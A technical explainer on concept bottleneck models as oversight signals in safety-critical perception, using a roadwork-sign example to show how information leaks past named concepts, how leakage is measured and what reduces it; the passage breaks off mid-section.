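# Can Concept Bottlenecks Give Trustworthy Oversight Signals in Safety-Critical Perception Systems?

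## What is a concept bottleneck, and what would an operator use it for?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts concepts and then computes its output from them. Concepts are named properties of the input that a person can recognise, such as "triangular shape" or "red border". An ordinary image classifier computes a label from pixels through thousands of internal values with no agreed meaning, whereas a CBM has one layer, the concept layer, in which every value has a name. A person can therefore check what the model has found in an image and overwrite any wrong value.

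*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and form, although models that used named attributes to classify faces and animals date back to 2009. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images. Much of the interest comes from fields where mistakes are dangerous and people have to supervise the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such supervision for high-risk systems, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes. A concept layer seems well suited to this because its values are labelled with terms from the supervisor's own field. Whether a supervisor can trust those values depends on how the model produces them and how the rest of the network uses them.

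### One prediction, step by step

The running example is a driver-assistance system for highway construction zones, described by Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*. When the car's camera detects a roadwork sign, the system prompts the driver to take back control. The sign is white, triangular and red-bordered, with a construction-site symbol in the middle. We can treat these four properties as the concepts. Many other warning signs share the first three, so the symbol is needed to tell the roadwork sign apart from them.

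The concept detector g, usually a large image network, takes the camera image x and returns one raw score, or logit, per concept. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns each score into a value between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor f takes the four values and produces the output y, so the whole model is y = f(g(x)). The label predictor often just multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and puts the sum through another sigmoid.

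Suppose that dirt covers part of the symbol. The numbers below are invented, and the offset is −5.

| Concept | Raw score | Soft value | Hard value | Weight for "roadwork" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| red border | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| triangular | 3.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| construction-site symbol | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0 | 4 |

With the soft values, the sum is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.97 + 4 × 0.31 − 5 = −0.94, and the probability of "roadwork" is 0.28, so the car would not alert the driver. Anyone who inspects the concept layer can see that this is because the detector found a white triangle with a red border but no construction-site symbol.

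A person who knows that the symbol's predicted value is wrong can now set it to 1. The label predictor runs again on the altered values, and the sum rises to 1.82 and the probability to 0.86. Papers call this step an intervention, though "correction" is plainer. It requires no retraining, affects only this image, and changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues say explicitly that a correction shows how the output depends on a predicted concept, which is different from showing what would happen if the concept itself changed in reality.

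The table has two columns of concept values because designers can give the label predictor either soft or hard concepts. Soft concepts are scores or probabilities, while hard concepts are converted to 0 or 1, typically with a cutoff of 0.5. In the hard version of the example, the label predictor receives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the probability of "roadwork" falls to 0.12. Rounding removes the difference between a half-hidden symbol and no symbol, which can reduce accuracy in doubtful cases. Most published models use soft concepts, but the decimals can also hold information that the concept's name does not cover. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect, which researchers call leakage.

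The formula y = f(g(x)) ensures that the label predictor receives information about the image only through four numbers, but it does not ensure that the number labelled "triangular" represents triangularity and nothing else. The stronger property, called mediation, requires that the image affect the decision only through the named concepts, with their stated meanings.

Mediation, a property of the model, is easily confused with completeness, a property of the concept list. If the list lacks the construction-site symbol, for example, it is incomplete, because the remaining concepts describe a roadwork sign no better than they describe a dozen other warnings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition for a complete list as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the true concepts C are known, the image X adds almost no information about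 the label Y. The paper argues that incomplete lists are the normal case in real datasets. Even with perfect mediation, a model with an incomplete list will make mistakes that no correction can fix.

### Training the two parts

Each training image comes with its true concept values and its true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using this data.

In independent training, the concept detector learns to predict the annotated concepts from the images, while the label predictor learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts. When the two are combined after training, the label predictor receives the detector's predicted concepts, including any errors, even though it was trained only on the annotated ones.

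Sequential training starts with the same concept detector, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on its outputs. The label predictor can therefore adapt to patterns in those outputs. If the detector tends to give the construction-site symbol a score of 0.6 in rainy pictures, the label predictor can learn to treat 0.6 as meaning the symbol is present.

Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. λ sets how strictly the concept values must match their names. As λ goes to zero, the model turns into an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it behaves like a sequential one. In between, the detector can shift the concept values somewhat to help predict the label, which tends to raise accuracy but also encourages leakage. Knab and colleagues find all three schemes in current use, with none dominant.

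Training also affects how an operator corrects a concept. If the label predictor takes probabilities, the operator can enter a 1 or a 0 directly. Many sequential and joint models feed it raw scores instead, and no finite score corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the score with the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts as a group. On a traffic sign, for example, correcting the border color to red would also mean marking white as absent.

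### The experiments of 2020

The experiments that launched the field are now dated. Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, image networks from the 2010s, and had human concept labels for all their training data. The experiments still matter because a lot of later work reuses the bird data and the correction procedure.

One task was to grade the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using X-rays (36,369 data points), via ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The other was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, via 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For the X-rays, the measure is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

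| Model | X-ray grade, RMSE | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as an extra output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays the bottleneck cost nothing, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds it did cost accuracy, and joint training won back most of the loss. A theoretical sketch in the same paper suggests when a bottleneck should pay. For linear models with normally distributed inputs and very many training examples, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

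((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise in the concepts and in the label. With ten concepts, a thousand inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound is 0.1. Few, clean concepts help, then, at least in this idealised setting.

The network in the last row of the table had the lowest error on birds and also displays concepts. It computes its concepts and its label in parallel from the same internal values, so changing a displayed concept does not change the label. A safety engineer who wanted only a readable screen might prefer this network, but a bottleneck also makes the label depend on the displayed concepts.

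The test of that connection used a simulated expert, a program that replaced a concept's predicted value with its true one. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes, which it picked in random order. Independent models gained the most, as one would expect, since their label predictors had learned from true concept values.

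In a joint X-ray model with a low λ of 0.01, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values made errors slightly larger. Replacing the X-ray label predictor with a single linear layer made corrections less helpful, though accuracy beforehand was about the same. The researchers had no explanation for this. A buyer therefore cannot tell from good concept and label scores alone how a model will respond to correction.

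The gains also reflect an ideal expert, since the program making the corrections never misjudged a concept. For the birds, the noisy annotations of single photographs had also been replaced with the majority value for the species, so all crows were labeled as having black wings. A correction could therefore add knowledge about the species that the photograph alone might not supply. To limit this, only visible body parts were corrected, and the paper calls the bird results optimistic.

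A smaller experiment is relevant to outdoor perception. Each bird species was pasted onto its own kind of background for training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, against 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appears on many backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them. According to the paper, this advantage should not be expected for every set of concepts, and an error near 50% is still too high to call the CBMs robust.

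### The main variants

Later designs mostly address two problems with the original: someone has to label the concepts, and the model may lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

Post-hoc models start from a network that has already been trained. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) finds a direction in the network's internal space for each concept, using either a separate set of images or the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. It then fits a simple model that predicts the label from an image's position along each of those directions.

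Label-free models are trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts and CLIP supplies the training signal. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces models that represent each concept with two vectors instead of a single number. One vector stands for "present" and the other for "absent", and the model mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. An operator corrects a concept by selecting one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can give the label predictor much more information than a yes or no.

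Hybrid models add a side channel, a deliberate path that takes unnamed information from the image to the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hybrid post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored 68.0%, compared with 52.0% for the version without a side channel and 70.1% for the original network. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the side channel may convey the concept that a person is trying to correct. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) continues work on such designs.

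### What an operator would do with it

An operator here is anyone responsible for auditing, supervising or correcting the system. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that combines monitoring with intervention, and say an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. The concept layer seems to offer both, because an operator can read its concept values and change them. It can serve three different purposes as an oversight signal, which is a reading someone uses to decide whether to trust, stop, investigate or correct the system.

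**Auditing before deployment.** An engineer can read the label predictor's weights and compare them with what the sign means. In the invented example, the symbol counts four times as much as any other concept, which is sensible. If "white" had the largest weight, the engineer could lower it before the car left the factory. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a global edit, because it changes the model's behaviour on every later image. An audit needs concepts that are accurate in the conditions the car will meet, such as rain and dusk. Above all, it needs mediation, because the weight on "triangular" measures the influence of triangles only if the concept's value stands for triangles. The auditor has time and can run tests, but must know both the domain and the limits of the readings.

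**Raising an alarm during operation.** A value near 0.5 for the symbol, or a "roadwork" output without any symbol in the concept layer, could prompt the driver to take over or a remote supervisor to look. For this to work, the readings must look odd when the decision is likely to be wrong. A statistical link may be enough for that, even without full mediation. However, nobody should take the absence of an alarm as reassurance, because if information reaches the decision by some other route, all four concepts can look right while the decision is wrong. The driver or supervisor also has to notice the warning and know the situation well enough to take control safely.

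**Correcting a live decision** is the most demanding use. The operator must spot the faulty concept, know its true value, and enter it in time, and the label predictor must then change its output in the right direction. Accurate concepts leave fewer faults to find. Without mediation, the correction may remove information that the label predictor was using, or leave the error in place because a side channel still carries it. Correction is almost useless to the driver, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, and a driver who can make out the construction-site symbol already knows what the system was meant to report. Correction makes more sense where there is time and where the concepts are easier to judge than the label. For example, most people can name the colour of a bird's wing without knowing the species, and a radiologist can check for a bone spur before accepting a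 grade.

All three jobs depend on people being able to use the readings. Knab and colleagues report that studies with real users are scarce, and that the existing ones often test whether the concept names make sense to people, not whether people can use them to find an error or make a better decision.

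## How does information get past the named concepts?

Leakage can occur even when every displayed concept is correct. Researchers measure leakage with two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information.

### Leakage in bits

The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before it is observed, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because the guess "heads" is almost always right. If Y has two possible values, one with probability p, then H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

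The mutual information I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) is the average drop in uncertainty about Y from learning A, where H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is zero if A doesn't help in guessing Y, and equals H(Y) if A determines Y.

Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept and Ĉᵢ the value in the concept layer. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). The displayed value contains more information about the label than the true value does.
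- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). The displayed value contains more information about another concept than the true value does.

In both cases, information counts as leakage only if it goes beyond what a perfect reading of the concept would provide. Red borders and triangles often occur together on real signs, so even a perfect "red border" reading is some evidence of a triangle, and that evidence is not leakage.

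Both definitions take one concept at a time, so they can miss information spread over several scores. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines leakage over the whole layer as H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C). The first term is the uncertainty about the label when all the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the model's concept values are known too. If the layer holds only the true concepts, the difference is zero.

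### Two signs with the same concepts

Suppose the developers of the roadwork detector leave the construction-site symbol off the concept list. A yield sign is also a white triangle with a red border, though it stands on its point and has no symbol. The three remaining concepts (white, red border, triangular) are therefore true of both signs. If the two signs appear equally often, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the true concept values doesn't reduce it. A label predictor that receives only those values gets 1, 1, 1 for both signs and is right half the time.

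The next example, also with invented numbers, uses a soft model. Its scores for "white" and "triangular" are the same for both signs, but its "red border" score is about 0.92 for roadwork signs and 0.98 for yield signs. In 99 of 100 images of each sign, the red-border score stays within 0.02 of that sign's value. The label predictor multiplies the red-border score by −200, adds 190 and applies the sigmoid.

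| Case | "Red border" value passed on | Sum | Probability of "roadwork" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork sign, soft score | 0.92 | 6 | 0.998 | roadwork |
| Yield sign, soft score | 0.98 | −6 | 0.002 | yield |
| Either sign, score rounded | 1 | −10 | 0.00005 | yield |
| Roadwork sign, operator enters 1 | 1 | −10 | 0.00005 | yield |

With soft scores, the model is right at least 99% of the time. The red-border score removes at least 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, while the true red-border value removes none, so nearly all the information the model uses to predict the label is task leakage.

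An operator would see nothing wrong, because all three concepts have high scores and all three are present on the sign. Rounding the scores leaves that display just as correct but cuts the accuracy to 50%. Retraining the label predictor on the rounded scores would not help, because its inputs are now identical for both signs.

The last row matters most for oversight. If an operator sees the roadwork sign's red border and correctly sets that concept to 1, the prediction changes from "roadwork" to "yield" and the driver gets no prompt. The percentile method of Koh and colleagues would not prevent this. Half the training images show yield signs, so the 95th percentile of the red-border scores lies among the scores for yield signs.

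In a model this small, an auditor could catch the problem by reading the weights, since a red border should not count so heavily against a roadwork sign. The clue is weaker if the label predictor takes raw scores, because the two signs then score 2.44 and 3.89, and a weight of about −4 is enough to separate them. With a hundred concepts and a label predictor of several layers, there may be no single weight that reveals the problem.

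*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so the presence of these two concepts cannot separate them. But a detector can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

### Why soft scores hold more than a yes or no

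A concept detector doesn't have to be trained to pass on information beyond its named concept. It in effect draws a boundary between images with the concept and images without it, and its score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Two images on the same side therefore get different scores, and the differences reflect what else is in the images.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, so the correct value for both concepts was always "no". They used sequential training, so the odd-or-even labels did not influence the concept detector. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

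They traced the surplus to the first principal component of the digit images, the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. The detector's confidence that a digit was not a 4 or not a 5 partly reflected the digit's shape.

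*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a two-dimensional example. Four clouds of points lie at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half. Knowing the half does not help to predict the label, but knowing the height does, and the soft score is a compressed version of the height. The label predictor copies the majority label of the three most similar training examples.

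| Test | Accuracy with soft scores | Accuracy with rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four clouds, uninformative concept | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Clouds in which the concept is never present | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Clouds in which one label makes the concept undecidable | 99.7% | 51.9% |

The last row complicates the definition. For one of the two labels, the clouds with and without the concept lie on top of each other, so the detector gives an uncertain score. The label predictor learns to associate uncertain scores with label 0. This is formally task leakage, because the true concept value is nearly useless for predicting the label. Yet an operator would want an uncertain score when the detector cannot determine whether the concept is present, and rounding removes this legitimate uncertainty along with the rest.

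How much information leaks also depends on engineering details unrelated to the concepts. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, label accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts, 95.9% with concepts predicted by a detector with linear outputs, and 89.5% when the detector had sigmoid outputs. High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept list is relevant to the task. All these experiments used small networks on digits or artificial points, so the percentages will not carry over to a road camera, but the geometry behind them does not depend on the size of the network.

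### Joint training and missing concepts

In the digit experiment, leakage was a by-product. Havasi and colleagues explain that joint training can reward it directly, because a small distortion of the concept scores adds little concept error and can greatly reduce label error.

The two signs show that a small increase in concept error can allow a much larger drop in label error. The usual penalty for a present concept is −ln of its score. If both signs scored 0.98 on "red border", the average penalty would be 0.020. Lowering the roadwork score to 0.92 raises the average to 0.052, an increase of 0.032. The average label penalty then falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to about 0.002. With λ as the weight on concept error, the distortion lowers the total penalty for any λ below roughly 22.

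To test the effect of λ, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several CBMs separately on the same concepts and then connected the detector of one to the label predictor of another. The hybrid should work if "red" means red in both models, but fail if each detector has developed a private code with its own label predictor. They used artificial pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts. As they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, the original models still predicted the label almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the hybrids and the agreement with the true concepts fell to chance.

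At that extreme, an operator would at least notice that the displayed concepts were wrong. The problem is harder to notice at a moderate λ, where the scores stay on the correct side of 0.5 but their exact values encode extra information.

Joint training does not always produce a private code. On the bird photographs, with every attribute labelled and λ = 1, exchanging detectors reduced accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on average. The label predictors identified at least 98.2% of the species in that dataset when given the true attributes, so other information could add little. Exchanging detectors would not reveal a leak that both detectors share, such as one that comes from differences between the images themselves.

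The pressure to pass extra information through the named concepts grows when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the label is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They then removed the third concept and jointly trained a CBM with the other two. Those two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label is a coin flip, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A network trained on their true values reached 75%, while the CBM exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1.

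To find the source, they measured how well each of the two concepts' scores predicted the missing third concept. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A score with no information about the missing concept would have an AUC of 0.5, but both scores had an AUC of about 0.75 because the model had encoded the third concept in them.

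Including all three concepts in the layer reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Each concept's score still predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. This inter-concept leakage also distorted the audit by making the first concept appear more important in the trained label predictor than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

### Vectors and side channels

Concept embedding models widen the gap between what the label predictor receives and what an operator sees, because they give the predictor a vector for each concept, while the operator usually sees only one probability per concept.

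Concept whitening, a related design, can give the label predictor information that the displayed concept values don't show. It aligns each concept with one part of the network and removes the correlations between the parts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to tell whether a digit is below 4, and aligned two parts with "is a 1" and "is a 2". The concepts looked clean when judged by a single summary value for each part, but the label predictor had access to each part's full activation map, a grid of values. A separate network given any one of these maps could identify a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95% accuracy. The weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the answer.

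Adding spare capacity does not reliably keep extra information out of the named concepts. In the three-concept task, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra unnamed unit, hoping it would represent the missing concept. It did so only in some runs, and sometimes it held information about the two named concepts instead.

A side channel is the only route that designers add deliberately. One unnamed bit, 1 for roadwork and 0 for yield, would solve the two-sign problem. The three displayed concepts could then be perfectly accurate but have no effect on the output, so correcting them would not change it. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage for this reason, and treats the channel as an extra representation shared by all the concepts.

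Havasi and colleagues nevertheless prefer a side channel to leaky scores. Their design uses hard named concepts and a channel of a few extra yes-or-no values. The operator can average out the channel to get a prediction from the named concepts alone, and so see whether the original prediction depended on the channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) scores this comparison by the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same without the channel. For the two signs, that share would be about one half.

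### Can hard concepts leak?

Lockhart and colleagues found that rounding removed the surplus accuracy in their first three tests, and they conclude that it prevents leakage completely. But Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, state that hard concepts also leak, relying on an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with meaningless concepts.

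In that experiment, each concept randomly split the space of digit images into a "true" side and a "false" side. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The soft column shows leakage of the kind described above. The hard column is weaker evidence, because a random cut through the images is itself informative. If most 0s and 6s fall on one side, the true value of the "concept" already helps predict the label, so that information has not leaked under the definition I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). The hard column does show that the answers to enough meaningless yes-or-no questions describe an image quite well. A long concept list can therefore predict the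 label for reasons no expert would accept.

Hard concepts can leak in the strict sense through the detector's mistakes. Suppose a model has ten concepts that are truly present on both roadwork and yield signs. The detector misses each concept on 20% of roadwork signs, perhaps because the symbol clutters the image, but on only 1% of yield signs. If the misses are independent, the detector misses at least one concept on 89% of roadwork signs and finds all ten on 90% of yield signs. A label predictor that predicts "roadwork" whenever a concept is marked absent is then right about 90% of the time, even though it receives only 0s and 1s and the true concepts carry no information about the label.

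These numbers are also invented, but Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn of a similar shortcut, in which a label predictor relies mostly on how many concepts are active, not which ones. They propose testing for this by shuffling the concepts before they reach the label predictor. If accuracy does not fall, the decision did not depend on the concepts' names.

The label predictor can learn such patterns only if it trains on the detector's outputs. Havasi and colleagues rule this out by using independent training for their hard models. Some of the disagreement is also about the definition of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as label information that soft concepts contain and hard ones lack, so a hard model cannot leak under that definition, however informative its mistakes are.

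### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these problems to the training objective. Concept training pushes the value zⱼ in the concept layer to predict concept cⱼ, which raises the mutual information I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ), but it doesn't penalize zⱼ for carrying other information. zⱼ could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly, as long as the concept could be read from it. The red-border score carries extra information on a small scale, since 0.92 and 0.98 are both correct for the concept but differ from each other.

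Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a second requirement that, once the true concept is known, the image should provide no further information about zⱼ. Formally, training also lowers I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). For a yes-or-no concept, the target raw score is 3 for every image with the concept and −3 for every image without it. The penalty is the squared distance from that target, scaled by a factor γ. Training would pull the raw scores of the roadwork and yield signs, 2.44 and 3.89, towards 3. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain. An operator who corrects a concept enters 3 or −3, the values the detector was trained to produce, so percentiles aren't needed.

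To test the idea, they left some known properties out of the concept lists and measured how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts already explained. In MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm with simple objects), the label was object shape and the omitted property was the object's horizontal position. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the bird images, they omitted more than half of the available attributes or attribute groups.

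| Model | Leaked, robot arm | Leaked, CIFAR-10 | Leaked, birds | Label accuracy, robot arm | Label accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Label accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 100% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 10.7% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
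| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The robot-arm results show the same effect as the two-sign calculation, but in a trained network. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, and the ordinary CBM predicted the label with 99.9% accuracy. A model that passes on only rounded concepts predicted the label with 24.2% accuracy. The named concepts were therefore nearly useless for predicting the label, and a display of the concept predictions would not have revealed this, because they were all correct.

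The CBM also leaked information that had no bearing on the label. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, its concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation. The MCBM reduced this figure to zero at every setting of γ. This supports the argument that a network keeps surplus information unless something in training removes it, even when there is no reward for keeping it.

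The remedy is much weaker on photographs. With the strongest penalty, leakage on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On birds it fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but accuracy also dropped by four points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when images vary a lot, as road-camera images normally do. They also report that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error, and that corrections worked better in MCBMs.

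A low leakage figure can also be misleading. On Shapes3D, the MCBM with a low γ showed only 2.5% leakage about the omitted colours, yet it still identified the object's shape every time, while a model limited to rounded concepts was right about 30% of the time. Information about shape was evidently still passing through the bottleneck, but the leakage figure covered only the colours.

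## How is leakage measured, and what lowers it?

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, so researchers have developed separate tests for leakage. Some estimate the surplus information in the concept layer, and another swaps parts between models to see whether the parts still work together. All of them need labelled images, so developers can run them before deployment but not on the road.

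### Scoring each concept

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for each kind of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) covers task leakage, and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) covers inter-concept leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write CTL for concept i as

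CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

To compute the leakage score, a developer runs the detector on test images with known concepts and labels. For each concept, the developer estimates how many bits the displayed value ĉᵢ provides about the label y, subtracts the bits that the true value cᵢ provides, and divides the difference by the entropy of the label. Negative results count as zero. The model's score is the average over all concepts.

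In the two-sign example, the red-border score gives about 0.92 bits of information about the label, the true red-border value gives none, and the label has an entropy of 1 bit. CTL for "red border" is therefore 0.92. The scores for "white" and "triangular" are the same for both signs, so their CTL is 0, and the model's average CTL across the three concepts is 0.31.

ICL compares two displayed values with each other:

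ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ))).

Suppose the detector also scored "white" slightly lower on roadwork signs than on yield signs. The two scores would then rise and fall together, although both true values are always 1. If each score independently falls on the wrong side for 1% of images, ICL for the pair is about 0.86. Espinosa Zarlenga defines inter-concept leakage slightly differently, pairing one concept's displayed value with the other's true value.

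The formulas use the mutual information, which developers have to estimate from a limited number of images. One way is to sort the scores into bins. With bins 0.1 wide, 0.92 and 0.98 fall in the same bin and the CTL for "red border" is zero, but with bins 0.05 wide the CTL is 0.92. Moreau and colleagues avoid bins by placing a small bell curve on each score and adding up the curves. They set the width of the curves to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the fifth root of the number of images. For 1,000 images of the two signs, the width is about 0.008, narrow enough to keep the two groups of scores apart.

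Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how a model behaves under correction and outperform existing measures. An experiment by Moreau and colleagues partly supports this. They trained four models to sort news articles by topic, using a picture and a short text, and then replaced predicted concepts with their reference values. The model with a CTL of 0.005 kept improving. The one with a CTL of 0.027 improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. The other two had almost the same CTL, but the one at 0.377 got worse while the one at 0.388 barely changed. The model at 0.388 also detected its concepts much less accurately, so a developer cannot predict the effect of a correction from CTL alone.

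According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including weak concept supervision, an incomplete concept list, and a label predictor that is too simple for the task. For example, a predictor that only adds up weighted values cannot compute the rule "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so joint training pushes the detector to put the answer into the scores. This may be why corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues gave their X-ray model a single linear layer.

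Concept embedding models leak information about the label by design, as Parisini and colleagues point out, so changing the training settings will not stop the leakage. Parisini and colleagues also found that these models leak information between concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on the CUB bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They could not reconstruct the models' predictions from the displayed concept scores alone, because the missing information about the species was in the concept vectors.

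A low score can also mean that the concepts play no part in the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives both scores for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model appears almost free of leakage, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept values contain little surplus information because the prediction doesn't depend on them. An auditor who compared only leakage scores would therefore choose the model whose displayed concepts are least connected to its output.

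Both scores also depend on the quality of the concept labels. In the news experiment, no person labelled the concepts. Moreau and colleagues had a language model propose them, and used CLIP and a text model to score how well each one fitted a picture and its text. CTL therefore measures information beyond those models' scores, which is not quite the same as information beyond the concept.

### Scoring the whole layer

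CTL and ICL can both be zero even when the concept scores together reveal the label. Suppose a detector gives "fur" and "tail" each a score of either 0.90 or 0.94, with each value coming up half the time. The two scores are equal for cats and different for dogs. Neither score alone provides any information about the animal or predicts the other score, but comparing the two always identifies the animal.

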